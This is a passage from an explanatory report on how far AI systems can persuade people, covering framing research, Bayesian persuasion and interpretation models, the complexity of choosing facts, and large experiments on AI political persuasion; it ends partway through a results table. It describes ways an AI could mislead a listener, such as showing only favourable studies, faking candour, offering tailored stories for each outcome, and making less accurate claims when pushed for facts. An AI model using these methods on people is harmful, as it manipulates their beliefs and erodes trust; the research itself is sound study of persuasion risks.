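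A persuader might do better by fitting the frame to the listener's values. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found in 2013 that American conservatives supported environmental protection more after reading about pollution as contamination, which appeals to purity, than after reading about the harm it does. Willer and other colleagues later found that candidates with left-wing economic policies gained support when they defended those policies in terms of family and tradition, but this is not an independent replication because Willer worked on both projects. Cardiff University's *In persuasion, ignore style at your peril* (2025) suggests fitting the type of evidence to the listener too, such as by giving statistics to one person and a first-hand report to another.

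An AI that knew the resident well could do this better than a leaflet. If she cares more about the city's history than about carbon emissions, it might tell her that the charge would protect the old market square. But it would still be choosing among reasons, and she could reply that traffic doesn't harm the square.

### Do striking words beat plain reasons?

Most experiments on rhetoric test one device on one issue. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, tested 14 devices on 12 British policy issues, from fracking to a sugar tax. They used each device to write one argument for each side of each issue, making 336 arguments, many based on speeches in Parliament. Then 3,317 people compared pairs of arguments and said which was more persuasive.

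Appeals to expertise did best on average, with a 53% probability of being the strongest of the 14 devices. Personal attacks and metaphors did worst. Arguments about costs, benefits and side effects tended to beat populist appeals that set ordinary people against elites. The devices people preferred mostly correspond to familiar schemas, such as argument from expert opinion and argument from consequences. If rhetoric were much stronger than argument, we would expect roughly the opposite ranking, with vivid language at the top.

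The devices differed only modestly in persuasiveness, though, and arguments that used the same device varied much more. Comparisons with other countries, for instance, were among the most persuasive arguments for nationalising the railways but among the least persuasive for closing large shops on Boxing Day. Of seven other features, including emotional language and readability, only length clearly mattered, with longer arguments doing somewhat better. The same arguments tended to do well regardless of people's age, education or past vote, which suggests that tailoring messages to such groups would add little.

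People may call an argument persuasive without being persuaded by it. They may rate appeals to experts highly, for example, because they think such appeals ought to persuade them. So Blumenau and Lauderdale ran a second experiment with 6,600 new people, who each read a paragraph for a policy and a paragraph against it. For some people, the paragraph for the policy used the highest-rated arguments and the paragraph against it used the lowest-rated. For others, it was the reverse. Support for the sugar tax was 19 percentage points higher when the arguments for it were the higher-rated ones, and the difference was above 10 points for half of the 12 issues.

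This gap, like the one in the disease problem, is the difference between results in two opposite conditions. But it appeared even though everyone heard both sides, and framing effects tend to be small in that situation. Hearing an opponent seems to weaken a frame more than it weakens a good argument, at least when the opponent's arguments are bad.

The experiment may still have underestimated the effect of rhetoric. Every argument was written text, and a metaphor may work better in a speech. Blumenau and Lauderdale wanted to include personal stories but couldn't write suitable ones for every issue. They also measured effects only right after people read the arguments.

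*Rhetoric That Shifts Votes* examined 37 televised Danish debates in which representative audiences voted before and after. It tentatively concluded that debaters who argued fairly and thoughtfully were likely to win. Druckman, reviewing the wider literature on persuasion, calls it "fragmented, with few generalizable findings". Decades of research would probably have found a rhetorical device that reliably beat all the others if one existed.

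### Agreeing before arguing

Rhetoric might also help arguments work instead of competing with them. *Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) begins with the 2018 Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh gave incompatible testimony. In a poll before the hearing, 42% of Americans were unsure whom to believe. Days later, only 22% were unsure. Everyone had access to the same testimony, but 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh.

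This need not mean that anyone was irrational, because what a piece of evidence implies depends on background assumptions, such as which witnesses are reliable. In the simplest model that Freeborn and colleagues use, evidence affects belief in a claim only through one such assumption. Once two people have seen the evidence,

their gap on the claim = leverage × their gap on the assumption,

where leverage is how much more probable the claim is if the assumption is true than if it is false.

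Suppose the resident and her neighbour both think that the charge is 80% likely to be good for the city if the council spends the money well, and 30% likely otherwise. The leverage is then 0.5. If the neighbour is 90% confident that the council will spend the money well and the resident is 30% confident, their estimates for the charge differ by 30 points. If the resident's confidence rose to 70%, the gap would shrink to 10 points. An AI might therefore persuade her more by discussing the council's record than by giving her another fact about buses.

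Freeborn and colleagues looked for signs of this in 3,051 discussions on Change My View, a forum where people mark replies that changed their minds. They used a language model to label which of ten strategies each reply contained, then a statistical model to estimate how each strategy related to success. A positive coefficient means replies with that strategy were more likely to succeed.

| Strategy | Coefficient |
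|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Establishing credibility | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Emotional appeals | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions | −0.37 |
| Deflecting | −0.48 |

One poster argued that a well-paid job he disliked would be better than a badly paid job he enjoyed. An unsuccessful reply began by telling him what was wrong with his reasoning. A successful one agreed with him up to a point, saying that moving from a fun job at $25,000 to a dull one at $70,000 would probably make the person replying happier too. It then argued that extra money matters less once a person is comfortable. The concession may have helped, but the successful reply also contained a good argument.

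The evidence that concession causes people to change their minds is fairly weak, partly because people may concede more readily to posters who already seem open to persuasion. Freeborn and colleagues tried to allow for this by having a language model forecast each discussion's outcome from its first part, but even after adjustment the forecasts were slightly worse than a simple reference forecast. They also hadn't yet controlled for topic or the length of replies. The labels overlap, since citing evidence could count as either credibility or logical reasoning. The negative coefficient on logic doesn't establish that reasons put people off, and Freeborn and colleagues advise caution about it.

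The model's explanation is also incomplete. If the AI concedes something the resident already believes, her belief about it doesn't change, and neither does anything she infers from it. To persuade her, the concession has to change some other belief, most plausibly one about the AI. A speaker who admits that the charge will hurt some drivers seems more honest than one who doesn't. Freeborn and colleagues similarly think that empathy lowers epistemic vigilance, the checks people apply to a message and its source before accepting it.

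A made-up example shows how much this could matter. The resident thinks it 40% likely that the charge would shorten journeys, and the AI tells her about a study which found that it would. She thinks there is an 80% chance that an honest AI would report this if the charge works and a 20% chance if it doesn't, while a dishonest one would report it either way. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI is honest, it is rational for her to raise her estimate only to 43%. If its concessions have convinced her that the chance is 80%, it is rational for her to raise her estimate to 61% after hearing about the same study.

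Here rhetoric accounts for most of the change in her view, but it can't move her past 73%, the level she would reach if she trusted the AI completely. Rhetoric that works only through trust can therefore reduce a rational listener's distrust, but it can't move her further than the evidence would if she fully trusted its source. It can still mislead her, because an AI can fake candour. This may stop working if every chatbot starts by conceding something, because she could no longer use a concession to judge which ones are honest.

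### Stronger, or only cheaper?

Researchers measure the effects of framing and argument differently, so the two can be compared only roughly. If ratings like the resident's have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a guess, the disease problem's effect of 0.60 standard deviations would be a difference of 18 points between the two wordings, or about 9 points from neutral. A typical health message would gain 1 or 2 points from its framing. The unconstrained AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments moved people by 13.9 points on real policies, mostly, it seems, by giving them facts and reasons.

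By this estimate, even the most famous framing effect is smaller than the effect of a good conversation. But reading about the disease takes less than a minute and the conversation takes a quarter of an hour, so framing has a much larger effect per second of attention.

We can't learn from human experiments how persuasive the best possible frame would be, because researchers usually compare two or three wordings that they wrote themselves. An AI could try thousands, or choose a favourable wording for every fact in a long conversation, and the small advantages might add up. But it may also run out of new wordings sooner than new arguments, because there are many facts about a road charge and only so many ways to say that one household in ten would pay it.

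The evidence from studies of people gives little support to the idea that framing can persuade them far more than argument can. It shows that framing takes little effort, is hard to detect, and works best when people have no firm opinion and hear no reply. An AI would therefore gain most from framing when it has only one sentence to use and nobody argues back, such as on a council form asking residents whether they want to keep their off-peak discount.

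## How far evidence and interpretation can move a belief

Experiments can't show how far the best possible message would move someone, so economists have studied the question mathematically. They assume a listener who updates her beliefs by fixed rules, then work out the most any persuader could achieve. In one model, the persuader controls which evidence the listener receives. In another, she already has the evidence and the persuader tells her what it means.

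Suppose the resident thinks it 30% likely that the charge would shorten journeys, and would sign a petition for the charge if she thought this 50% likely. Her 30% is the prior, and the probability she gives it after hearing from the AI is the posterior. The two models differ on how often the AI could get her signature.

### Choosing the evidence

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor trying to convince a judge. The judge thinks 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which witnesses to question and which tests to order, but he must by law report the full results honestly. The judge knows how he designed the investigation, and she is Bayesian, meaning she revises her beliefs by the rules of probability.

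The judge convicts no one if there is no investigation, and only the 30% who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with a deliberately imperfect investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it points to the guilt of all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A judge who sees such a result thinks guilt is 50% likely, so she convicts. She convicts 60 defendants in 100, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor planned it this way.

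No investigation could get him more than 60. A rational listener can't expect new evidence to raise her belief on average, because if she did, she should have raised it already. Her possible posteriors must therefore average out to her prior, as they do here (60% × 0.5 + 40% × 0 = 0.3). If her prior is q and she reaches a threshold t some fraction of the time, her average posterior is at least that fraction times t, and it can't exceed q. So

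probability of reaching t ≤ q ÷ t.

The same limit applies to the resident. An AI that had to persuade her in this way could get her signature at most 60% of the time. It could make her 90% confident at most one time in three. If she had started at 5% confidence, it could bring her to 50% at most one time in ten.

The prosecutor's best investigation also leaves the judge only just persuaded when she convicts, and certain of the defendant's innocence when she acquits. Any stronger evidence of guilt would be wasted, because the prosecutor could have won more convictions by leaving her less sure in each one. A resident whom an AI had only just persuaded in this way might change her mind again after hearing one more fact from a neighbour.

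In the model, an AI trying to raise the judge's average belief, rather than get her past a threshold, can gain nothing. Yet the unconstrained AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments raised average agreement by 13.9 points. Agreement with a policy isn't a probability, and the facts may have supported the AI's side more than people expected. But part of the explanation is probably that people make less allowance than the judge does for how a persuader chooses its evidence.

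### What the listener has to know

The judge is protected by knowing how the prosecutor selected the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention two institutions that provide this kind of knowledge, the US rule that prosecutors must disclose evidence favourable to the accused and the registries in which medical researchers describe a trial before enrolling anyone. They also show that the prosecutor can withhold results without changing the outcome, provided that he can't forge the ones he shows and the judge knows which investigation he ran, because she can then treat his silence as a sign that the results hurt his case. No other way of communicating with the same judge would gain him more, so the limit holds even if he can't commit himself to honesty.

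The resident knows much less about the AI. Suppose it has twenty studies of charges in other cities, and each study has a 60% chance of finding shorter journeys if charges work and a 40% chance if they don't. If charges don't work, about eight of the studies will still find shorter journeys. Suppose the AI shows her only those eight. If she assumes they are the only studies, her belief should rise from 30% to 92%. If she knows there are twenty and that the AI would show her every favourable one, she can work out that the other twelve didn't find shorter journeys, and her belief should fall to 8%.

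Three favourable studies are enough to move the trusting version of the resident past 50%. Even when charges don't work, more than 99% of the time the AI would have at least three such studies, so the 60% limit has almost disappeared. Fact-checking wouldn't help her, because every study is real. She would have to ask what the AI had left out. That is probably harder than spotting false claims, which people in the 2026 experiments were already bad at.

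Tadepalli raises a different doubt in *Bayesian persuasion*: in most real cases, nobody could define all the possible states of the world. This makes the persuader's best strategy hard to calculate. The limit still holds, because q ÷ t involves the probability of only one claim, such as that the charge would shorten journeys.

### Choosing what the evidence means

Often the evidence is public and people argue about how to interpret it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a persuader who can't change the data but can offer an interpretation of them. An interpretation assigns one probability to the observed data if a claim is true and another if it is false. Its fit is the average of these two probabilities, weighted by the listener's prior. The listener adopts the persuader's interpretation if it fits at least as well as her current one, and then updates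 her belief by Bayes' rule.

Say that another city introduced a charge and its journeys got shorter. The resident thinks there was a 60% chance of this whether or not charges work, so she has learned nothing from it. The AI tells her that if charges work, shorter journeys were bound to follow, and if they don't, there was only a three-in-seven chance. The fit of this interpretation is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

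It fits as well as her own, so she adopts it. Her belief that charges work rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 50%, and she signs the petition.

The AI can't take her any higher with these data. By Bayes's rule, her posterior for a claim is

prior × probability of the data if the claim is true ÷ fit of the interpretation she adopts.

The middle term is at most 1, and she adopts only an interpretation that fits at least as well as her current one. Therefore

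posterior ≤ prior ÷ fit of her current interpretation.

If her current interpretation had a fit of 0.3 or less, there would be no ceiling. The AI could tell her that journeys always get shorter when charges work and never otherwise. That interpretation has a fit of 0.3 and would make her certain.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's first proposition gives the same limit for every possible state of the world. It also shows that if a listener will consider any interpretation, a persuader can lead her to any set of beliefs within the limit. In their example, an investor called Pat thinks 20% of managed funds are good, and a broker wants to sell him one that did well last year. Pat thinks good funds have a 75% chance of a high return and bad funds a 25% chance, so the fit of his interpretation is 35%. On his own, he would think the fund 43% likely to be good. The broker can raise this to at most 0.2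 ÷ 0.35, or 57%, which is enough for a sale. If she says that a high return proves the fund is good, her interpretation has a fit of only 20%, and Pat rejects it because his own fits better. If Pat thought only 10% of funds were good, she could raise his belief to at most about 33%, and he wouldn't buy.

The better an interpretation fits the data, the less it can change a belief, because data that were bound to look as they do give the listener little information.

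### Why noise helps the persuader

A listener's current interpretation fits noisy data badly even if it is correct. If a city's traffic rises or falls each month like a coin toss, any particular ten-month record has a probability of about one in a thousand. After seeing the record, an AI can offer an explanation that makes it look inevitable. With a prior of 30% and a fit of 0.001, the formula sets no ceiling.

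Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. Suppose an investor starts by thinking every success rate equally likely. If the same rate applies to all the entrepreneur's companies, the next one has a 57% chance of success. A persuader says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the chance to 80%. The observed record has a probability of 8.3% under this interpretation, against 1.7% under a constant rate, so the investor accepts it even if the rate never changed. An investor willing to consider any interpretation could be persuaded that the next company has a 99% chance of success.

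The paper also applies its method to *Good to Great*, a business book about 11 companies that had beaten the stock market for 15 years after a less impressive period. It compares the idea that the companies changed at the turning point with the idea that their expected returns never changed. The first idea fits the original 30 years of data eight times better, partly because the book's author picked the companies after seeing how well they had done. Over nearly 20 more years, the companies did slightly worse than the market. With those years included, the first idea fits 25% less well than the second. The book was still among the five bestselling business books in 2016–17.

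More data therefore protect the resident only if the data are hard to reinterpret. A trial that the city designed in advance, with an agreed test of success, gives the AI fewer patterns to explain than a long record of monthly traffic counts does.

Talking to people privately also helps the persuader. Pat's friend Oscar thinks 40% of funds are good, and his current interpretation has a fit of 64%. The broker could persuade either man alone. But an interpretation that fits well enough for Oscar raises Pat's belief to only 38%, so no single public message persuades them both. A chatbot that talks to each man separately avoids this problem.

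### How much the listener overlooks

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's listener is naive. She doesn't come up with her own interpretations, doesn't discount those that serve the persuader's interests, and ignores that the persuader chose an interpretation after seeing the data. She also switches completely to the better-fitting interpretation instead of splitting her confidence between the two.

Splitting weight between the two interpretations would protect her only sometimes. Suppose she starts by weighting them equally, then adjusts for how well each fits. If her own interpretation has a fit of 0.3 and leaves her belief at 30%, the AI could raise that belief to 65%, whereas without splitting it could have made her certain. But if her own interpretation has a fit of 0.6 and still leaves her at 30%, the AI could raise her belief to 53%, slightly above the 50% ceiling without splitting, by using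 an extreme interpretation that she would otherwise have rejected outright.

An opposing persuader protects her more reliably. Someone who dislikes the charge could tell her that journeys in the other city were bound to get shorter with or without it. This interpretation fits the evidence perfectly, so no other can fit better, and it leaves her belief at 30%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if one persuader wants the listener's belief to be higher, another wants it lower, and she will consider any interpretation, the only stable outcome is that she keeps her prior belief.

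This stops the AI from misleading her but also from teaching her. A juror who hears two skilled lawyers dispute a piece of evidence would reach the same verdict as if that evidence didn't exist. By contrast, when lawyers compete over which evidence to reveal, the theory predicts that between them they will reveal all of it.

An opponent who only tells the truth protects the listener less, because the true interpretation often fits the evidence poorly. In the entrepreneur example, a persuader facing an opponent who gives only the correct interpretation can still move the investor's belief to 99%. If the opponent instead chooses the best-fitting interpretation that leads to the correct belief, the persuader can move it to at most 76%. A scientist who insists that part of the pattern is chance may therefore lose to someone whose explanation fits the evidence better.

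The order of the speakers could also matter. In one extension of the model, the first interpretation changes the juror's starting belief, and a prosecutor who speaks first can win a conviction that no later reframing can undo. In political framing experiments, however, Chong and Druckman found that people usually gave more weight to the latest frame.

### A story for every outcome

In the cases so far, the persuader has seen the data before interpreting them. Aina (2024) shows in *Tailored Stories* that a persuader can also offer several interpretations before seeing the data, and let the listener pick whichever fits best once the data arrive.

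Suppose the city is about to try the charge for a month. The AI tells the resident two stories.

- If charges work, traffic will fall at once. If they don't, there is a three-in-seven chance that it falls anyway.
- If charges work, traffic will rise at first while drivers try new routes. If they don't, there is a three-in-seven chance that it rises anyway.

Traffic had a 60% chance of falling under the first story and a 40% chance under the second, so she believes the first if traffic falls and the second if it rises. Either way, her belief that charges work goes from 30% to 50%. No rational listener could expect this beforehand, because the average of her posteriors is higher than her prior.

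A limit remains because each story must fit its own outcome at least as well as the other story does. A story that raises her belief to p when traffic falls can give falling traffic a probability of at most 0.3 ÷ p, and it must give the rest to rising traffic. If p were above 0.6 for both stories, each would give its own outcome a probability below one half, so it would fit the other outcome better than the story meant for that outcome. With two possible outcomes, the AI can therefore bring her to 60% whatever happens, but no further. If she had started at 50%, it could have made her certain. The AI would have more freedom if there were more possible outcomes, and less if she already held an interpretation.

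Aina's main example is a politician who tells voters before an election both that the voting system is fair and that someone may rig it. Voters who expected him to win believe the first story if he wins and the second if he loses. The method also suits an adviser who can't see some of the client's information, which is roughly an AI's position when it knows little about its user.

### The two limits compared

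The table shows how often an AI could bring the same resident from 30% to 50%.

| What the AI chooses | What the resident overlooks | How often it can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence, by a rule she knows | Nothing | 60% of the time |
| Which of twenty studies to show | The studies it left out | More than 99% |
| The interpretation, when she thought the two possible results 60% and 40% likely | That the AI chose it after seeing the result | Always |
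| The interpretation, when she thought the two possible results 90% and 10% likely | The same | 10%, when the rare result occurs |
| Two interpretations in advance, when she has none of her own | That the AI prepared one for each result | Always |

The first and third rows show most clearly, in formal terms, how framing is less constrained than evidence. In both the prosecutor's investigation and the AI's interpretation, the favorable result is certain if the claim is true and has a three in seven chance if it is false. But the prosecutor has to commit to the investigation before he knows the result, and 40% of the time it goes against him. The AI offers its interpretation after the result is known, so it never has to accept a bad one.

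This supports the rival of the ceiling argument less than it seems to, because the first and third rows assume different listeners. The listener in the first row understands how the persuader selected the evidence, while the listener in the third doesn't understand how it selected the interpretation. When the listener is equally naive about evidence, as in the second row, evidence also works almost every time. Most of the difference between the first and third rows therefore comes from how much the listener allows for selection. The fourth row shows that interpretation can even be the weaker method when the data turn out as the listener expected.

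An interpretation is also a reason, so the resident could ask why shorter journeys would be so unlikely if charges didn't work. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to framing in the narrow sense. In its model, the wording changes the listener's prior, and the persuader then supplies evidence in the usual way. If a good slogan raised the resident's prior from 30% to 35%, the AI could get her signature about 68% of the time instead of 60%.

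Small changes in a prior belief can matter more when the evidence is fixed. Suppose a judge convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. She starts out thinking 33% of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor's reports recommend conviction for all the guilty and half the innocent. After a recommendation to convict, she thinks guilt is just under 50% likely, so she never convicts. A wording that moves her prior from 33% to 33⅓% brings her to exactly 50%, and she convicts in about two thirds of cases. (The paper's text swaps the guilty and the innocent, but its numbers fit this version.) The model takes the effect of each wording as given, so only experiments can show how far wording moves people.

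### Finding the right facts

These limits describe the best a persuader could do, but a persuader may not be able to find the best message. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, argues that finding it is hard even for a computer. In his model, a persuader has a collection of true facts, each of which rules out some possibilities, and wants to disclose a selection that raises the listener's belief in a claim above a threshold. The listener accepts the facts without asking why the persuader chose them.

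The persuader can select from 40 facts in about a trillion ways. They can't just choose the facts that look favourable, because each fact can change what the others imply. For example, it sounds good that a bus company bought 50 new buses until the listener learns that it scrapped 80 old ones.

Wojtowicz argues that finding a persuasive selection of facts is an NP-complete problem. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the ones in NP that are at least as hard as all the others. Nobody has found a quick method for solving NP-complete problems, and most experts think there isn't one. If Wojtowicz is right, persuasive selections of facts are hard to find but easy to check. This might explain why people accept other people's accounts of public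 information when they could have worked out their own.

The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is to show that a quick solution to it would also solve a problem already known to be hard. Wojtowicz uses exact cover, the problem of deciding whether some of the sets in a given collection together contain every element exactly once. The chosen sets therefore can't overlap, but the printed proof requires only that no element belong to all of them. For example, no element is in all three of the sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}, and together they contain 1, 2 and 3, so they would count as an exact cover under the proof. Yet every two of them overlap, and no selection from them is an exact cover.

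Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, found this error and a reason why the proof couldn't have worked. The proof sets the threshold at 1, which means the listener must become certain. True facts can only rule possibilities out, so if any selection of them makes the claim certain, disclosing all of them does too. The persuader therefore doesn't need to search for the right selection.

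Persuasion becomes hard again when the threshold is below 1, because a fact can then rule out ways for the claim to be true as well as ways for it to be false. Grastien also uses exact cover to prove that persuasion is NP-hard in this case. A simpler version of the construction uses set cover, another NP-complete problem, which asks whether a given number of possibly overlapping sets can cover every element.

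Imagine 14 equally likely scenarios. The charge works in four and fails in ten. Drivers switch to side streets in three of the failures, the buses can't cope in another three, and roadworks cancel out the gains in three more. The AI has three reports. Each rules out two of these three types of failure, and no two reports rule out the same pair. But each also rules out one of the successes, a different one each time. No report rules out the fourth success or the tenth failure.

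| Reports disclosed | Scenarios left where it works | Scenarios left where it fails | Resident's belief that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The AI does best by disclosing just enough reports to rule out all three types of failure. The same holds with k reports if each type of failure has k scenarios and each report still rules out one success. Her belief can't exceed 50% while any type of failure remains. Once none remains, it is (1 + k − r) ÷ (2 + k − r), where r is the number of reports disclosed, so each extra report lowers it. If the threshold is the value of this formula at r = b, for some b smaller than k, the AI can reach it only if b or fewer reports rule out every type of failure. A quick way to decide whether it can would therefore also solve set cover, so persuasion is NP-hard. Since anyone can quickly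 check a proposed selection of reports, it is NP-complete, as Wojtowicz said.

### What a hard search means in practice

Wojtowicz adds that the computation needed to find a persuasive selection can, in the worst case, "grow exponentially in the number of facts considered". NP-completeness alone does not imply this. One basis for expecting it was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Persuasion is still NP-complete, and there may still be no quick method for it, but the case for expecting it to take exponential time is now weaker.

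The theorem also concerns the hardest cases and reaching an exact threshold, but a persuader can usually settle for getting close. Suppose there are 100 reports in the set-cover example and the best selection uses ten. A simple method picks whichever report rules out the most remaining types of failure, then repeats. If this method used twenty reports, the resident's belief would be 98.8% instead of 98.9%. Near misses may matter more with other collections of facts, but the theorem doesn't show that such collections are common.

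Some cases need no search. Wojtowicz points out that cherry-picking is easy when each fact is a separate measurement of the same thing. The AI with twenty studies only had to leave out the unfavourable ones. Choosing an interpretation can also be easy if the listener will consider any of them, because the formula for the limit also gives the best one. Wording it so that she finds it believable may take more work.

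Other versions of the problem are also hard in the worst case. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) shows that when a listener chooses among options with independent payoffs, calculating how well the persuader can do is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. Dütting and colleagues show that if the evidence is fixed, finding the best wording is NP-hard, even for a persuader that knows exactly how each wording would change the listener's prior. Choosing the wording and the evidence together is easier to do approximately, and small errors in predicting the listener's reaction then do less damage.

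If persuasive combinations of facts are hard to find, that limits both humans and AIs, but not equally. Human campaigners have probably missed many good combinations, and a system that can try millions has more to gain. The theorem therefore gives little support to the ceiling argument's claim that skilled humans already achieve most of what argument can.

### Language models in persuasion games

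Researchers began testing language models in these games in 2025, usually with other language models as the listeners. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the theory's abstract signals with text. In one game, a professor writes recommendation letters for strong and weak students, and an employer decides whether to accept the students. Other games involve a courtroom and policing. Each player's strategy is the prompt that guides its language model. The method starts with a few prompts for each side and works out how each side should play them against the other's. Each side then looks for a prompt that does better against the other's current strategy, and the process repeats until neither can improve. Li and colleagues report that the method reproduces the theory's results in the classic problems and finds effective strategies in longer conversations.

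Dütting and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 to study advertising by a clothing brand. The models wrote slogans and estimated what customers would believe after reading them, while ordinary optimisation software chose which discounts to offer. This method makes it easy to search through wordings, but the quality of the result depends on how accurately the models estimate customers' reactions.

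In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) measured how far one model could move another's position on 475 items drawn from online debates and similar sources. The listener, a small model called Llama-3.1-8B, chose one of seven positions from strong opposition to strong support. DeepSeek-R1, the most persuasive model they tested, moved the listener by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. When the persuader was a copy of the small model, the averages were 0.04 and 0.42.

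The larger figure exceeds what the theory would normally allow. Suppose a rational listener always reports the position closest to her average opinion. Her report can be half a point too low before the conversation and half a point too high after it, so a persuader could gain at most one point on average from rounding. Apart from rounding, her posteriors would have to average out to her prior. Either the evidence was better than Llama's prior implied or, more likely, Llama gave it too much weight.

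Cheng and You also trained an even smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for changing the listener's position. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points, and it also became more persuasive to two models it hadn't trained against. But the choice of listener mattered more than the training. DeepSeek-R1's single messages moved Mistral-7B, one of those two models, by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as they moved Llama. Forty-five human participants judged Llama's changes of position to be mostly reasonable, but the study didn't test persuasion on people.

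## Experiments comparing facts, frames and hidden slant in AI conversations

The two views lead to different predictions about human listeners. If the limits on argument don't apply to framing, an AI that tells the resident stories, appeals to her values or builds rapport should change her mind more than one that gives her facts about buses. If the ceiling argument is right, no AI should persuade her much more than a skilled human could, whatever it says, and improvements in AI should add less and less persuasive power.

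### Eight instructions

The largest test is in the 2025 experiments for which Hackenburg and colleagues built their reward model. In them, 76,977 people in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave each AI one of eight instructions. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible. Five others were to give facts and evidence, argue as in a debate, point to social norms, tell stories, or reframe the issue in terms of the listener's moral values. Another was to use deep canvassing, a method from doorstep campaigning in which the persuader asks open questions and listens without judging. The last described all these strategies and let the AI choose.

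With the basic instruction, AI moved people by 8.3 points on the 100-point scale. The table shows how the other instructions compared. The last two columns cover only the third experiment, which used some of the strongest models then available.

| Instruction | Points compared with the basic instruction | The same, third experiment | Fact-checkable claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
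| Information | +2.3 | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Free choice of strategies | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |

This is nearly the opposite of what the rival view predicts. Stories did no better than the basic instruction, and reframing and deep canvassing did worse. The pattern was similar for human persuaders in the 2026 experiments that pitted AI against debaters. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts, and Hackenburg and colleagues found these conversations no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so they may have turned to stories when facts weren't working.

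In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the kind of claim seems to matter too. In the third experiment, the social norms instruction produced nearly as many claims as the debate instruction but was about 2 points less persuasive. Perhaps this is because a statistic about how many residents support the charge, though checkable, gives the resident little reason to support it herself.

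The claims also explain only part of the total effect. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims and moved people by 9.4 points. At 0.3 points each, the claims would account for only 1.7 of those points. Their share would be larger if the first few claims persuade people more than later ones, as the logarithmic pattern in the 2026 experiments suggests. Even so, deep canvassing used only one to three claims per conversation and moved people about 6.8 points, nearly two thirds as far as the information instruction did. The rest of the effect could come from reasons that contain no checkable fact, from the AI's manner, or from participants trying to give the answer they think the researchers want. So the experiments provide better evidence about what makes a persuasive AI slightly more so than about why it persuades people at all.

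Information about the listener made the AIs only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some AIs the person's starting rating and her explanation of it, and trained others on details such as age and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1. Matching arguments to people could in principle help a great deal, as the example of the bus users and the tram line showed. Either people respond to the same arguments more similarly than they do in that example, or the AIs couldn't identify which argument each person needed.

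### The cost in accuracy

The AI's claims were less accurate when it gave more facts. Across the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of the AI's claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% under the other instructions to 62% under the information instruction. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

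Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that false claims are a by-product of asking a model for so many facts and don't themselves help to persuade people. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more false ones were no more persuasive. They also told one model to make information up, and it persuaded people no better than before. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

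The team also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instruction, training and personalisation would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who started out disagreeing. About 30% of the AI's claims would be inaccurate. A shift of 26 points would take the resident from 30 to 56, just past the middle of the scale. That would matter a great deal in a referendum, though she would support the charge only weakly.

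### Taking facts away, and adding them to newer models

Researchers can also measure what facts contribute by forbidding the AI to use them. Hause Lin and colleagues did this in a study of voters, published in *Nature* in December 2025, that used 12 models and covered three elections. They concluded that facts and evidence made the AI more persuasive. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that banning facts may make the AI worse in other ways. For example, it can't answer the resident when she asks how much the charge would cost her.

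Chen and colleagues instead gave seven newer models the information instruction from the 2025 experiments. In two experiments with 19,145 people, those in the AI groups discussed either a higher minimum wage or cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. Overall, the information instruction did no better than a plain instruction to persuade. The results of the second experiment, from November 2025, show why. The figures are shifts towards the AI's side in the share of people who supported the policy.

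| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 points | 20 points |
| GPT-5 | 20 points | 11 points |
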